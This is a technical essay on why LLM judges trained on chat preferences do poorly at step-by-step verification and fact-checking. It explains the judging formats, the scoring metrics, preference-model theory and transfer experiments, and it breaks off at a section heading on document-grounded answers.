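# Why LLM judges built for single answers struggle to verify reasoning chains and factual claims

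## What LLM judges do and how they came to be trained on chat answers

An LLM judge is a large language model that reads another model's output and returns a verdict, a score or a written critique. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive. A judge can grade thousands of answers in minutes, and developers can use the grades to rank models on a leaderboard, select the best of several candidate answers, or provide the reward signal in training. The practice took shape in 2023 around predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. Developers have since used judges for other tasks, such as finding the faulty step in a long mathematical argument or deciding whether a document supports a claim. Skill at predicting preferences carries over only partly to these tasks, and researchers disagree about why.

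### The main formats, on one example

*Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) represents a judge as a function that takes an input (p, q, R) and returns an output (c, j). In the input, p is the protocol (the instructions and grading rubric), q is the original question, and R is the set of responses under review. In the output, c is an optional written critique and j is the judgment. Changing the format means changing p, and with it the contents of R and the form of j.

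A small arithmetic problem shows the differences. It comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the paper that established the practice. Benjamin buys 5 science-fiction novels at $20 each, 3 history books at $30 each and 2 philosophy books at $45 each. What does he pay? The right total is $280. Suppose a model answers like this:

1. Novels: 5 × 20 = 100.
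2. History: 3 × 30 = 90.
3. Philosophy: 2 × 45 = 80.
4. Total: 100 + 90 + 80 = 270.

Suppose it also remarks that the history book won a national prize in 2019.

In **pairwise judging**, the judge compares this answer with another and picks the better one or declares a tie. In the original case, one chatbot answered $115 and the other $295, and GPT-4, acting as judge, picked $295 and called it correct. Even if GPT-4 had done the arithmetic perfectly, it could only have chosen the first answer, the second answer, or a tie, and none of these verdicts means that both answers are wrong.

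In **pointwise judging**, the judge sees one answer and scores it or accepts it. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how models handle human-rights questions, for example, the judge receives one question and one response, and returns a label (aligned or misaligned) and a rating from 1 to 9, with no written reasoning. Xu and colleagues use the word verification for the variant in which the judge only decides whether the answer is correct. A judge's mistakes are easier to identify in verification than in scoring. Calling the bookshop answer "correct" is clearly wrong, while it is hard to say whether a 6 out of 10 for the same answer is right or wrong.

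**Reference-based judging** gives the judge the known solution, here $280, so that it can compare instead of solving the problem itself. With this reference, the judge catches the incorrect $270. If it compared only the totals, it would miss a solution that had a mistaken 80 in step 3 but reached 280 in step 4 through a second mistake.

**Step-level verification** looks for that kind of error. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics, prompts the judge to answer yes or no for whether each step is correct. The right answers for the bookshop solution are yes, yes, no, no. The arithmetic in step 4 is correct, but it uses the wrong figure of 80, and *Hard2Verify* counts any step that relies on an earlier error as wrong. In a second version of the task, the judge names only the first wrong step, or returns −1 if it finds none. A judge that correctly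 rejects a solution still fails this version if it names the wrong step.

In **grounded fact-checking**, the judge receives a document and a claim and decides whether the document supports the claim. It does not check the arithmetic. If the publisher's page lists the history book as shortlisted in 2019, the prize claim fails. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) makes a corresponding distinction for steps in a reasoning chain. A step is grounded if it agrees with the question and any supplied evidence, and valid if the inference contains no error. If step 1 had read 4 × 20 = 80, the multiplication would be valid but the step would be ungrounded, because Benjamin bought five novels. Step 3 is grounded but invalid, because it takes the right numbers from the question and multiplies them incorrectly.

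For step-level work, developers also use a more specialised tool, the process reward model (PRM). Lee and Hockenmaier explain that this is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a number for each step instead of text. A threshold then turns the numbers into accept or reject. Developers train PRMs on two kinds of data: labels for whether each step is correct, and estimates of how likely a solution is to reach the right final answer from that step onward. They can produce the estimates without human annotators as long as they know the answer. Pandit and colleagues object that PRMs measure only whether a step could lead to a correct answer, not whether the step is correct. That criticism fits PRMs trained on the estimates much better than those trained on the labels.

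### Turns and steps

A turn is one message in a conversation, and a step is one inference or action inside a longer piece of work. The bookshop answer is one turn with four steps. The two counts vary independently, so an answer can be both single-turn and multi-step. A single reply can contain fifty steps, while a ten-message chat about holiday plans may contain no inference worth checking. *Hard2Verify* contains 200 single answers with 1,860 steps, an average of just over nine each.

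Where a step begins is partly convention. Lee and Hockenmaier list several ways to split an answer into steps, including by sentence, at blank lines, or with another language model. Pandit and colleagues had the models that wrote the solutions mark their own steps. The same argument might have six steps under one rule and twenty under another, which makes per-step scores from different benchmarks hard to compare.

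Judges can also make mistakes when a conversation has more than one turn. When Zheng and colleagues split a two-turn conversation across two prompts, GPT-4 sometimes lost track of earlier replies. In one case the user asked for a plan based on "your second example", and the judge looked up the second example in the wrong chatbot's answer. Putting the complete conversations into one prompt greatly reduced the problem. The judge had failed to find the right message, and it could stop making this mistake without getting any better at checking an inference.

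### From MT-Bench to fine-tuned judges

Older automatic metrics scored a text by its similarity to a reference text, which works badly for open-ended questions with many good answers. Zheng and colleagues proposed using GPT-4 in place of human raters and built two tests of the idea. MT-Bench has 80 hand-written questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories from writing to mathematics. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the reply they prefer.

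The headline result was that GPT-4 agreed with people over 80% of the time. On the first turn of MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. These figures exclude ties and verdicts that flipped when the answers were swapped. Including them lowers the figures to 66% and 63%. In both cases, GPT-4 agreed with the experts about as often as they agreed with each other, which explains why the method spread.

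But the judge was matching human preferences. The standard prompt lists accuracy as one of six factors, alongside helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail, and the judge combines them into one verdict. Zheng and colleagues call this a limitation. A judge could score very well on such a test while giving accuracy little weight, provided the human voters did the same.

GPT-4 was also costly, and its owner could change it without notice, so several groups trained smaller open models as judges. Zheng and colleagues trained one on 20,000 single-turn votes from Chatbot Arena. They merged votes that both answers were bad with ordinary ties, so the judge could not distinguish two good answers from two bad ones.

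Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *PandaLM*, started from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 single-turn tasks with answers that average only 65 tokens (word fragments). They collected pairs of new answers from five small open models and had GPT-3.5 choose the better answer or declare a tie, with a reason. They discarded pairs whose verdict changed with the order of the answers, which left 300,000 training samples. They wanted the judge to reward conciseness, clarity and formality as well as correctness, and they cut off every input at 1,024 tokens. For testing, they kept about 1,000 of 2,500 human-labelled items. They removed those on which the annotators disagreed, because such items required extra knowledge or information that was hard to get, as most fact-checking does.

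*JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) used a similar method with a stronger teacher model, GPT-4. The tasks, 105,000 in all, came from Alpaca-style collections and shared ChatGPT conversations, and 11 open models supplied the answers. GPT-4 scored these answers and gave reasons, both with and without a reference answer.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) built the training data for Auto-J, the judge in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, from public records of human preferences, keeping only the first turn of each conversation. GPT-4 wrote the judgments, and the team kept a pairwise judgment only where it matched the human vote. That left 3,436 pairwise judgments, to which they added 960 judgments of single answers. The 58 scenarios included exam questions and code, so the data covered some reasoning, but the pairwise labels still recorded which answer somebody had preferred.

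*Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) uses pointwise scoring. GPT-4 expanded 50 hand-written rubrics into 1,000, then wrote 20,000 instructions to go with them and 100,000 responses, each meant to deserve a particular score from 1 to 5. The team limited the material to realistic exchanges between a user and a chatbot. Every input also includes a reference answer worth a 5, so the judge does not have to solve the task itself.

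Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, took these four judges as representative of the type and noted that all four had been trained on single-turn evaluation. *FairJudge* (2026) similarly describes JudgeLM and PandaLM as products of "fixed evaluation settings". Zhu and colleagues report, however, that JudgeLM extends to multi-turn chat, so the single-turn description fits its training better than its intended use.

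Many judges in use today have had no such training. *JudgeBench* (2024) separates fine-tuned judges from prompted ones, which are general models given grading instructions. According to *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025), frontier models used this way, without further training, compete with reward models trained specifically to score answers. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents for misaligned behaviour in 35 scenarios, uses GPT-5 mini as a judge with two written rubrics. A prompted model counts as a chat judge mainly because of how researchers tested it. The data used to train PandaLM or Auto-J cannot explain its mistakes. At most, they might come from the general training on human preferences that chat models receive, which Zheng and colleagues credited for how closely GPT-4 matches human taste.

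Xu and colleagues provide the most direct look at what judge training data contains. In 2025 they pooled 1.4 million existing samples, mostly from datasets of 2024 or later, to train a judge for reasoning tasks. The pairwise samples were largely about chat, verification was underrepresented, and questions from the newer, harder reasoning datasets were missing. To fill these gaps, the team added synthetic data and trained its FARE judges on the resulting 2.5 million samples. The original pool also contained step-level data, although the step-level part of the final set is entirely mathematics. These findings come from assembling one training set and may not represent the whole field. But the pool drew on sources that had already produced successful judges, which suggests that training data still favored chat after the first generation of judges.

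### How to score a judge

The obvious measure of a pairwise judge is accuracy, the share of pairs in which it picks the better answer. But the order of the answers can change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers, it gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. **Consistent accuracy** therefore counts a pair only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders. Random guessing scores 25% on this measure instead of 50%, and a judge that always prefers the first answer scores zero.

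Verification needs two numbers. The **acceptance rate on correct items** (TPR, for true positive rate) is the share of correct steps or answers that the judge accepts. The **detection rate on wrong items** (TNR, for true negative rate) is the share of wrong ones that it rejects. "Positive" here means correct, the reverse of a medical test. **Balanced F1** is the harmonic mean of the two:

Balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR)

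A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a judge cannot make up for a low true negative rate (TNR) by accepting most answers. Pandit and colleagues point out that this measure differs from the ordinary F1 score, which uses precision (the share of accepted items that are correct) instead of TNR. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) applies the same definitions to whole proofs.

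Take a judge that accepts 99% of correct steps and rejects 10% of wrong ones. In *Hard2Verify*, 1,080 of the 1,860 steps are correct, or 58%. On such a set the judge's raw accuracy is 0.58 × 0.99 + 0.42 × 0.10, or about 62%. Its balanced F1 is 2 × 0.99 × 0.10 / 1.09, or about 18%. Two even simpler judges make the contrast clearer:

| Judge, on a set with 58% correct steps | Raw accuracy | Ordinary F1 | Balanced F1 |
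|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 99% of correct steps, rejects 10% of wrong ones | 62% | 75% | 18% |
| Accepts every step | 58% | 73% | 0% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 54% | 50% |

The first judge scores well above the coin on raw accuracy and ordinary F1, even though it misses nine in ten errors. A real model had similar results. On the step labels in *Hard2Verify*, Pandit and colleagues measured a TPR of 98.43% and a TNR of 10.13% for Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B, which gives a balanced F1 of 18.37%.

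Balanced F1 doesn't show whether a judge accepts too much or rejects too much. A judge with the two rates reversed, which rejected nearly everything, would also score 18%, so it helps to look at TPR and TNR separately as well.

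## Why checking a chain or a claim is a different task: the argument from structure

The tasks themselves give some reasons to expect judges to struggle. These reasons concern what a judge can learn from preference data, how small error rates build up over many steps, how steps depend on one another, and what information the judge has. They are theoretical, and each rests on assumptions that may not hold for real judges.

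### What preference data leaves open

Developers usually turn preference votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. A reward model gives each answer a a score r(x, a), where x is the prompt, and the chance that a voter prefers one answer to another depends on the gap between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

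The function σ turns any gap into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts r to make the recorded votes as probable as possible.

Now add a number c(x) to every score. It may differ from prompt to prompt, but it is the same for all answers to one prompt. The gap becomes

[r(x, a) + c(x)] − [r(x, b) + c(x)] = r(x, a) − r(x, b)

and c(x) has disappeared. Every vote is exactly as probable as before, so no quantity of votes can tell the two sets of scores apart. Take the bookshop question and the two wrong chatbot answers, $115 and $295. One reward model might score them −3 and −2, and another 7 and 8. Both predict that 73% of voters will prefer $295. If the developer accepts everything above zero, the first model correctly rejects both answers and the second accepts both.

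*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a popular method for training chatbots on preferences, describes this as a well-known under-specification. It also proves that the constant doesn't affect the best chatbot one can train with the scores, which may be why few people worry about it. The constant does matter to a verifier, which has to apply the same cut-off to different prompts. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) describes a related problem with combining several reward models. Each model could have different constants, so the minimum or median of their scores meant nothing. The paper therefore added a penalty that pushes the two scores in each training pair to sum to zero. This fixes the constant, but it doesn't make zero the border between right and wrong answers. If two wrong answers get different scores that sum to zero, one of those scores is positive.

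The derivation shows what the votes leave undetermined, but it doesn't show that a trained model will get it wrong. Because a network scores all prompts with the same weights, it might learn that an arithmetic slip lowers the score everywhere. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) claims only that such models could lack calibration across prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends testing calibration and later behaviour directly instead of treating the raw score as an absolute measure. A process reward model trained on steps labelled correct or incorrect avoids the problem because each label is already absolute.

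A judge that outputs "A is better" has no r or c(x), so the algebra does not apply to it, but its training has a similar gap. Its labels record which answer won, so it can match every label without ever judging both answers wrong. This is true even of judges trained specifically for reasoning. *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) built about 10,000 training pairs from mathematics and reading-comprehension questions. Each pair had one solution with the right final answer and one with a wrong one, and the prompt did not allow ties. *J4R* dropped questions on which the sampled solutions were all right or all wrong. Given such a pair, a judge can find a flaw in the first solution and choose the second without checking it.

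A good reply to this is that if the two answers in a pair differ in correctness and little else, a judge can only predict the winner by tracking correctness, and it could then use that skill on single answers. Xu and colleagues point out in *J4R* that the second answer also helps the judge by giving it an "other item" to anchor the assessment. People find relative judgments easier than absolute ones, and the same seems to hold for models that verify in writing. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers one at a time from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs tied. When asked to compare the two answers directly, it nearly always picked one, and the comparison recovered information that the coarse scores had hidden.

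But if judges do better on pairs because they have a second answer to compare against, their pairwise accuracy overstates how well they will do without one. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which studies the grading of students' mathematics, adds that scoring a single solution against a rubric depends more on checking logical validity and spotting missing steps than open-ended comparison does.

Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, come close to a direct test. They started with single responses, each labelled as meeting or failing a criterion such as correctness or safety. For each one, a language model wrote a second response to the same question that should get the opposite label and otherwise change as little as possible. Another model checked the result in both orders. The team then trained versions of Qwen3-8B,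 a small open model, and tested all of them on single responses. The scores are macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the two labels:

| Training | Average over six criteria | Correctness only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5 | 78.5 |
| Pairs only | 75.9 | 81.6 |
| Single labelled responses only | 87.9 | 94.5 |
| Both | 90.4 | 97.7 |

The judge learned rather little about single responses from carefully matched pairs alone, but the pairs helped when combined with absolute labels. Zangooei and colleagues explain that labelled responses to different questions differ in many ways at once, so the labels alone do not show which difference decided the verdict, while a matched pair does. They also argue that pairs help only if they do not conflict with what the absolute labels teach, and that pairs collected separately are unlikely to meet this condition. Ordinary chat votes are pairs collected separately.

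I would not attribute all of the gap between 81.6 and 94.5 to a missing threshold, because the judge trained on pairs was also tested with an unfamiliar prompt format.

 The experiment also covers only one small model and complete responses, not chains of steps.

### Small error rates over a long chain

Suppose a judge labels each step separately and its verdicts are independent, so that a mistake on one step makes a mistake on the next neither more nor less likely. Let its acceptance rate on correct steps (TPR) be 95% and its detection rate on wrong steps (TNR) be 60%. To pass a flawless solution of 20 steps, it has to accept all 20:

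0.95^20 = 0.36

It rejects almost two in three perfect solutions. Now put a single error at step 10. To name the right step, the judge has to accept the nine correct steps before it and then catch the error:

0.95^9 × 0.60 = 0.38

Raising the TPR to 99% without changing the TNR changes the results a lot. The last column counts rejections for any reason, including false alarms on correct steps, and assumes the other 19 steps are correct.

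| Judge | Accepts a flawless solution | First flags the error at step 10 | Rejects the flawed solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 95%, TNR 60% | 36% | 38% | 85% |
| TPR 99%, TNR 60% | 82% | 55% | 67% |

The first judge rejects more flawed solutions than the second, but in more than half of those rejections the first step it flags is the wrong one. The two judges have nearly the same balanced F1 on individual steps, at 74% and 75%. Two judges can therefore score about the same on a step-level benchmark even though one accepts twice as many perfect solutions as the other.

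False alarms do less harm in pairwise judging than in verification, where one is enough to get a correct solution rejected. A judge with a TPR of 95% wrongly flags one in 20 correct steps on average. When it compares two solutions of similar length, both get about the same number of false alarms, which partly cancel out.

Even tiny error rates matter when an argument is very long. A judge that accepts 99.9% of correct lines would pass a flawless 839-line proof only 43% of the time. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, generated 50 correct formal proofs averaging that length, then inserted one error into each of nine. Four leading models, asked only whether each proof was correct, scored between 48% and 69%, while calling every proof correct would have scored 82%. Since only nine proofs contained an error,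 most of the wrong verdicts from the two weakest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, must have been false alarms. Compounding of small per-line error rates would produce this pattern, but so might the proofs' deep nesting, with subproofs about five levels down.

Real verdicts are not independent, which can raise or lower these figures. For example, a judge might raise no false alarms on half of all solutions, perhaps those on familiar topics, and accept 90% of correct steps in the other half. Its average TPR is still 95%, but it now passes 56% of flawless 20-step solutions instead of 36%. More solutions pass because the false alarms are concentrated in half of them.

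Clustered misses make extra readings less useful. If a judge catches 60% of errors, three readings will catch 94% if its misses are pure chance, but still only 60% if it always misses the same errors. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) treats such shared blind spots separately because adding critics raises the detection rate only for errors outside them. Extra readings also produce more false alarms. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) counts a proof as wrong if the verifier flags any step in any of several runs. Under that rule, with a per-step TPR of 99% and eight independent runs, a flawless 20-step solution would pass 20% of the time, down from 82% with one run.

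Arkoudas and Batzoglou found signs of both random and systematic errors. GPT-5 rejected a shortcut with negations in three proofs but accepted a structurally identical one in a fourth. GPT-5.2 repeatedly misapplied the definition of a complementary formula, which was in its prompt, yet applied it correctly in other proofs. The figures that assume independence are best taken as a rough guide to how length matters, not as forecasts for any particular judge.

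### When a correct inference rests on a wrong step

The last step of the bookshop solution adds correctly but relies on the incorrect value 80. Researchers use several marking conventions, which differ on whether a judge should accept such a step.

Examiners often allow "error carried forward", so a student loses marks for the original slip but not for later work that follows correctly from it. *Hard2Verify*, by Pandit and colleagues, models the stricter rule on mathematics competitions, where a solution must be entirely correct to earn full marks. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) separates native errors, which are mistakes in the step itself, from accumulation errors, which are steps that are valid in isolation but have at least one false premise. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark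 on reasoning about sound recordings, takes a middle course. It counts a later step as correct if the step only restates or organises what came before, and as wrong if it uses the earlier error to advance the argument. If a model falsely reports a dog bark and later relies on it to choose an answer, the later step is also wrong and inherits the first step's error type.

Suppose the bookshop answer had an extra line before the total, listing the three subtotals. The conventions would then mark the last three lines as follows:

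| Line | Strict (*Hard2Verify*) | Error carried forward | Mukherjee and colleagues | *AudioProcessBench* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy: 2 × 45 = 80 | Wrong | Wrong | Native error | Wrong |
| The subtotals are 100, 90 and 80 | Wrong | Correct | Accumulation error | Correct |
| Total: 270 | Wrong | Correct | Accumulation error | Wrong |

The choice of marking rule can greatly change a judge's score. Suppose a 20-step solution has an error at step 10 and every later step relies on it. Strict marking counts all 11 steps from step 10 onwards as wrong. A judge that catches step 10 and then checks only whether each later step follows from the one before would have a TNR of 1 in 11, or 9%. With error carried forward, only step 10 counts as wrong, so the same verdicts would give a TNR of 100%. A low TNR under strict marking can therefore mean that the judge missed the error, or that it caught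 the error and applied a more lenient rule to later steps. Asking for the first wrong step avoids this ambiguity, because the conventions agree up to that point, but it leaves any later, unrelated error unexamined.

Strict marking also requires the judge to track which steps it rejected and which later steps rely on them, a task that seldom arises in chat evaluation. Some later steps may not be affected. If a proof treats two cases separately, for example, an error in the first does not invalidate the second. Mukherjee and colleagues propose recording these links explicitly. A model first identifies the earlier steps that each step needs, then checks the step against only those. A simple search through the links then finds every step that relies on an error.

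The assumption that verdicts are independent is least plausible when steps depend on earlier ones. Strict marking gives the judge 11 chances to reject the flawed solution, and if its verdicts were independent, a judge with a TNR of 60% would almost never miss all of them. But a judge that has accepted the false result at step 10 will probably also accept steps 11 to 20, because they agree with it.

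### Claims that the text cannot settle

A careful reader with enough mathematics can check the bookshop solution using only the question. But rereading won't show whether the history book won a national prize in 2019, as the answer claims, because the answer would look the same if the book had only made the shortlist.

An example from Lee and Hockenmaier shows that the way a judge can check a step depends on what other text it is given. A reasoning step states that Albert Einstein died in 1965. If the question includes the correct year, 1955, the step contradicts its source. If earlier steps say that Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76, the step contradicts the arithmetic. If neither is given, the step contradicts nothing in the text, and the judge must rely on a memorized date or on how plausible the sentence sounds.

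Suppose nothing in a set of claims indicates which are true, and the judge has no relevant memory. Whatever rule it follows, it will accept the same share of true claims as of false ones. If that share is 80%, its TPR is 80% and its TNR is 20%. The two rates always add up to 100%, so its balanced F1 cannot exceed 50%. A stricter prompt would raise TNR but lower TPR by the same amount. Longer reasoning would not help either, unless it brought back a forgotten fact or exposed a contradiction.

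Few real claims are this opaque. Large models remember a great deal, and they can recognize some false claims from the content alone, for instance when a date is impossible. Comparing answers can also reveal an error. If two answers give different years for Einstein's death, at least one is wrong, but a judge that sees a single answer can't make that comparison. The argument is strongest for obscure, recent or private facts. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* notes that checking is not universally easier than generating, and that spotting some false claims takes essentially the same expertise as producing the right answer. It also observes that current AI systems benefit most from verification when they add outside evidence, tools or formal checks.

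Missing evidence cannot explain every failure at fact-checking. In grounded fact-checking, the judge already has the source document. If judges do badly there too, something else must be the cause, perhaps difficulty reading long documents or combining facts from different passages. Missing evidence also explains little in mathematics, where the problem statement usually contains what a capable judge needs.

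### What the arguments predict

The arguments lead to different expectations, which makes it possible to test them against each other.

1. If preference training leaves the threshold open, judges trained on it should rank answers much better than they accept or reject them, and a modest number of absolute labels should close much of the gap. A judge that simply cannot follow the mathematics should do badly in both formats. The derivation does not predict whether judges will be too lenient or too harsh, since c(x) can be off in either direction. The leniency that expert-marked benchmarks find in weak judges therefore needs a further explanation.

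2. If errors compound, judges should reject more flawless solutions as the solutions get longer. This should affect judges that flag steps readily. For a judge that accepts 99.9% of everything, false alarms are rare at any ordinary length, and its trouble is the errors it misses.

3. If dependence between steps is a separate difficulty, judges should do worse on steps that inherit an error than on the step that introduced it, at least under strict marking. Showing the judge which earlier steps matter should help, even if it gets no new facts and no extra training.

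4. If evidence is what judges lack, giving them a relevant document should improve their verdicts on facts far more than giving them time to think. For mathematics the order should be reversed. Judges without evidence should also make mistakes of a recognisable kind, accepting false claims that sound likely and rejecting true ones that sound odd.

5. The number of turns in the training data should matter little in itself. None of the four arguments depends on how many messages a conversation has. A judge trained on preferences between long conversations should still lack a threshold for correctness, and a judge trained on single answers with a label for every step should not.

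## Tests that move chat judges to unfamiliar tasks

Researchers can test whether chat training is to blame by giving a trained judge a different task without retraining it. If the training does harm, the judge should do worse than the same model without that training. Several studies show that trained judges do worse on unfamiliar tasks, but far fewer include the untrained model, so it is often unclear whether the training did harm or merely failed to help.

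### Early judges outside their training data

Huang and colleagues tested PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus, the four judges from 2023 trained on single-turn answers, on one another's tests. Each judge came close to GPT-4 or beat it on its own test. On Prometheus's test, for example, Prometheus's scores correlated at 0.86 with the reference scores, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4. JudgeLM, which was trained to compare two answers, reached only 0.40. Prometheus also did badly on JudgeLM's test. It got 25% of pairs right when shown both answers at once, but 54% when it scored each answer separately and the team compared the scores. Much of its failure therefore came from the format of the request.

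The four judges also did poorly on multi-turn conversations from MT-Bench. JudgeLM scored 49%, Auto-J 52%, Prometheus 53% and PandaLM 55%, while GPT-4 scored 67%. JudgeLM trailed GPT-4 by 18 percentage points, compared with 2 on its own test. Huang and colleagues conclude that the judges had overfitted to the kind of evaluation they were trained on. But the questions and the models that wrote the answers changed along with the number of turns, and there is no score for the first turns alone. The judges transferred badly to this test, but the second turn may have had little to do with it.

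The team tested factual claims with HaluEval, a collection of correct and hallucinated answers, summaries and dialogue replies. Auto-J and Prometheus scored each item once with a prompt written for factuality and once with their original prompt. The team then searched for the cut-off that best separated correct items from hallucinated ones. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Judge | Question answering | Summaries | Dialogue |
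|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J, factuality prompt | 58% | 53% | 63% |
| Auto-J, original prompt | 60% | 53% | 65% |
| Prometheus, factuality prompt | 48% | 45% | 51% |
| Prometheus, original prompt | 49% | 47% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 | 58% | 63% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 73% | 72% | 85% |

Because the evaluation searched for a cut-off, a threshold that was too high or too low everywhere can't explain these scores. An offset that varies from prompt to prompt, like the constant c(x) in the Bradley–Terry derivation, still could. Telling the judges to look for factual errors made them slightly worse. JudgeLM and PandaLM similarly did not follow instructions to reason before giving a verdict, and kept to their usual output format. However, GPT-3.5, which had no judge training, did no better than Auto-J on question answering.

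Huang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning turned each judge into a "task-specific classifier", a model that sorts inputs into the categories of its training set and no longer follows general instructions. To test this, they trained three new models on each judge's data. The first was Vicuna, an open chatbot, which wrote its verdict as text. The second was Vicuna with its text output replaced by a small layer that produced only a label or a score. The third was DeBERTa, a model about 20 times smaller that cannot write text. On JudgeLM's test, they scored 82%, 82% and 81%. They also agreed with one another far more than with GPT-4. On Prometheus's test, their scores correlated at 0.95 or higher with each other and at about 0.63 with GPT-4's. DeBERTa fell well behind only on Auto-J's test, probably because many items were longer than the 512 tokens it could read.

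A model needs little general language ability to do well on these tests, so a high score is weak evidence of a general skill at evaluation. It is harder to tell whether the judge training destroyed such a skill, because the team did not test Vicuna or the other base models before that training.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, ran a more controlled experiment in which they kept the base model and the judging task fixed and changed which models had written the answers. The questions came from DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems. A group of weak models solved 17–26% of them on a single attempt, and a group of strong models solved 42–50%. The judges compared pairs of solutions, one correct and one incorrect, written by the same model. The team trained three base models with three methods on the weak models' answers,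 and all nine judges scored lower on the strong models' answers than on the weak models'.

A strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot, so this drop alone does not show a training effect, but two further results do. Training on strong models' answers instead raised all nine judges' accuracy on those answers, though by no more than 7.6 percentage points. With one exception, the judges trained this way also did worse on the weak models' answers, which is the opposite of what we would expect if strong models' mistakes were just harder to spot. Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions missing from their training data than on familiar questions with new answers, possibly because they had partly memorised which final answers were right. These results show that training data matters even when the task stays the same.

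### From complete answers to partial ones

In step-level beam search, a judge steers a model while it writes a solution. The model proposes ten possible first lines, and the judge keeps the best five. The model then continues each of the five in two ways, the judge picks the best five of those ten, and the process repeats until the solutions are finished. The judge therefore has to assess partial solutions, which developers did not design current judges to do.

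Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, tested ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters on this task as part of a benchmark called JETTS. They also tested reranking, in which the judge picks the best of ten complete answers. Their measure is normalized helpfulness:

h = (p_judge − p_greedy) / (p_oracle − p_greedy)

Here p_judge is the model's performance when the judge chooses, p_greedy is its performance when it always writes the most probable next token, and p_oracle is its performance when a perfect judge chooses. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems by itself and could solve 80% with a perfect judge. A judge that raises this to 64% scores (64 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.2. A negative score means the model would have done better without the judge.

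| Evaluator | Complete answers | Step-level beam search |
|---|---|---|
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.138 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 0.132 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 0.095 | 0.072 |
| Best reward model for complete answers | 0.113 | – |
| Process reward model, 7B | – | 0.195 |
| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.139 |

The two columns are not directly comparable because only the reranking scores include instruction following, where judges helped most. But the results within each column fit the training explanation. The best judges beat every reward model on complete answers but lost to a PRM a tenth of their size on partial ones. That PRM was trained to score steps in mathematics, but it also helped on code, where most of the judges did not.

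Other results from the same benchmark are evidence against a special difficulty with judging steps. A judge's helpfulness in reranking complete answers correlated strongly with its helpfulness in beam search. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a single "fundamental judging capability" underlies both, and they recommend using reranking in place of beam search because it takes less compute, except in studies specifically about how judges assess a process. Each point in their comparison is one dataset paired with one answer-writing model, so part of the correlation may only reflect that some datasets leave more room for help than others.

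They also tried a variant called lookahead, in which the model completes each partial solution before the judge compares them. If judges struggle because fragments are unfamiliar, this should help them. On mathematics, it helped seven of the ten judges, in some cases doubling or tripling their score, and slightly hurt the other three. On code, it helped five and hurt five. The gains on mathematics may not come from familiarity, because the PRM also gained, although it had trained on steps. A completed solution shows where a step leads, which is useful to any evaluator. Judges that were weak on complete answers tended to do better without lookahead, and the team suggests that short fragments were easier for them to assess.

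The judges were unreliable on complete answers. On two mathematics datasets, none consistently beat taking the most common final answer among the ten. On code, most made the results worse.

Judges also struggled with absolute scores. When they rated answers one at a time from 1 to 5, they often gave a 4 or 5 to many of the ten answers, and the most lenient judges gave all ten the same high score. Judges did better on nearly every dataset when they compared answers in pairs, as one would expect if preference training doesn't set a threshold for what counts as a good answer.

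The judges' written critiques did not help either. A model could revise its answer up to nine times in response to a critique, but the result was never clearly better than both its original answer and the judge's pick from ten independent answers. Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 of these revisions and found that some judges gave high scores to answers with real mistakes because the answers were easy to follow. Others criticized minor style issues in correct answers, which sometimes led the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Chat training could well produce this focus on style, but the team tested critiques from only three families of trained judges, with none from an untrained model for comparison.

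### Answers that depend on documents

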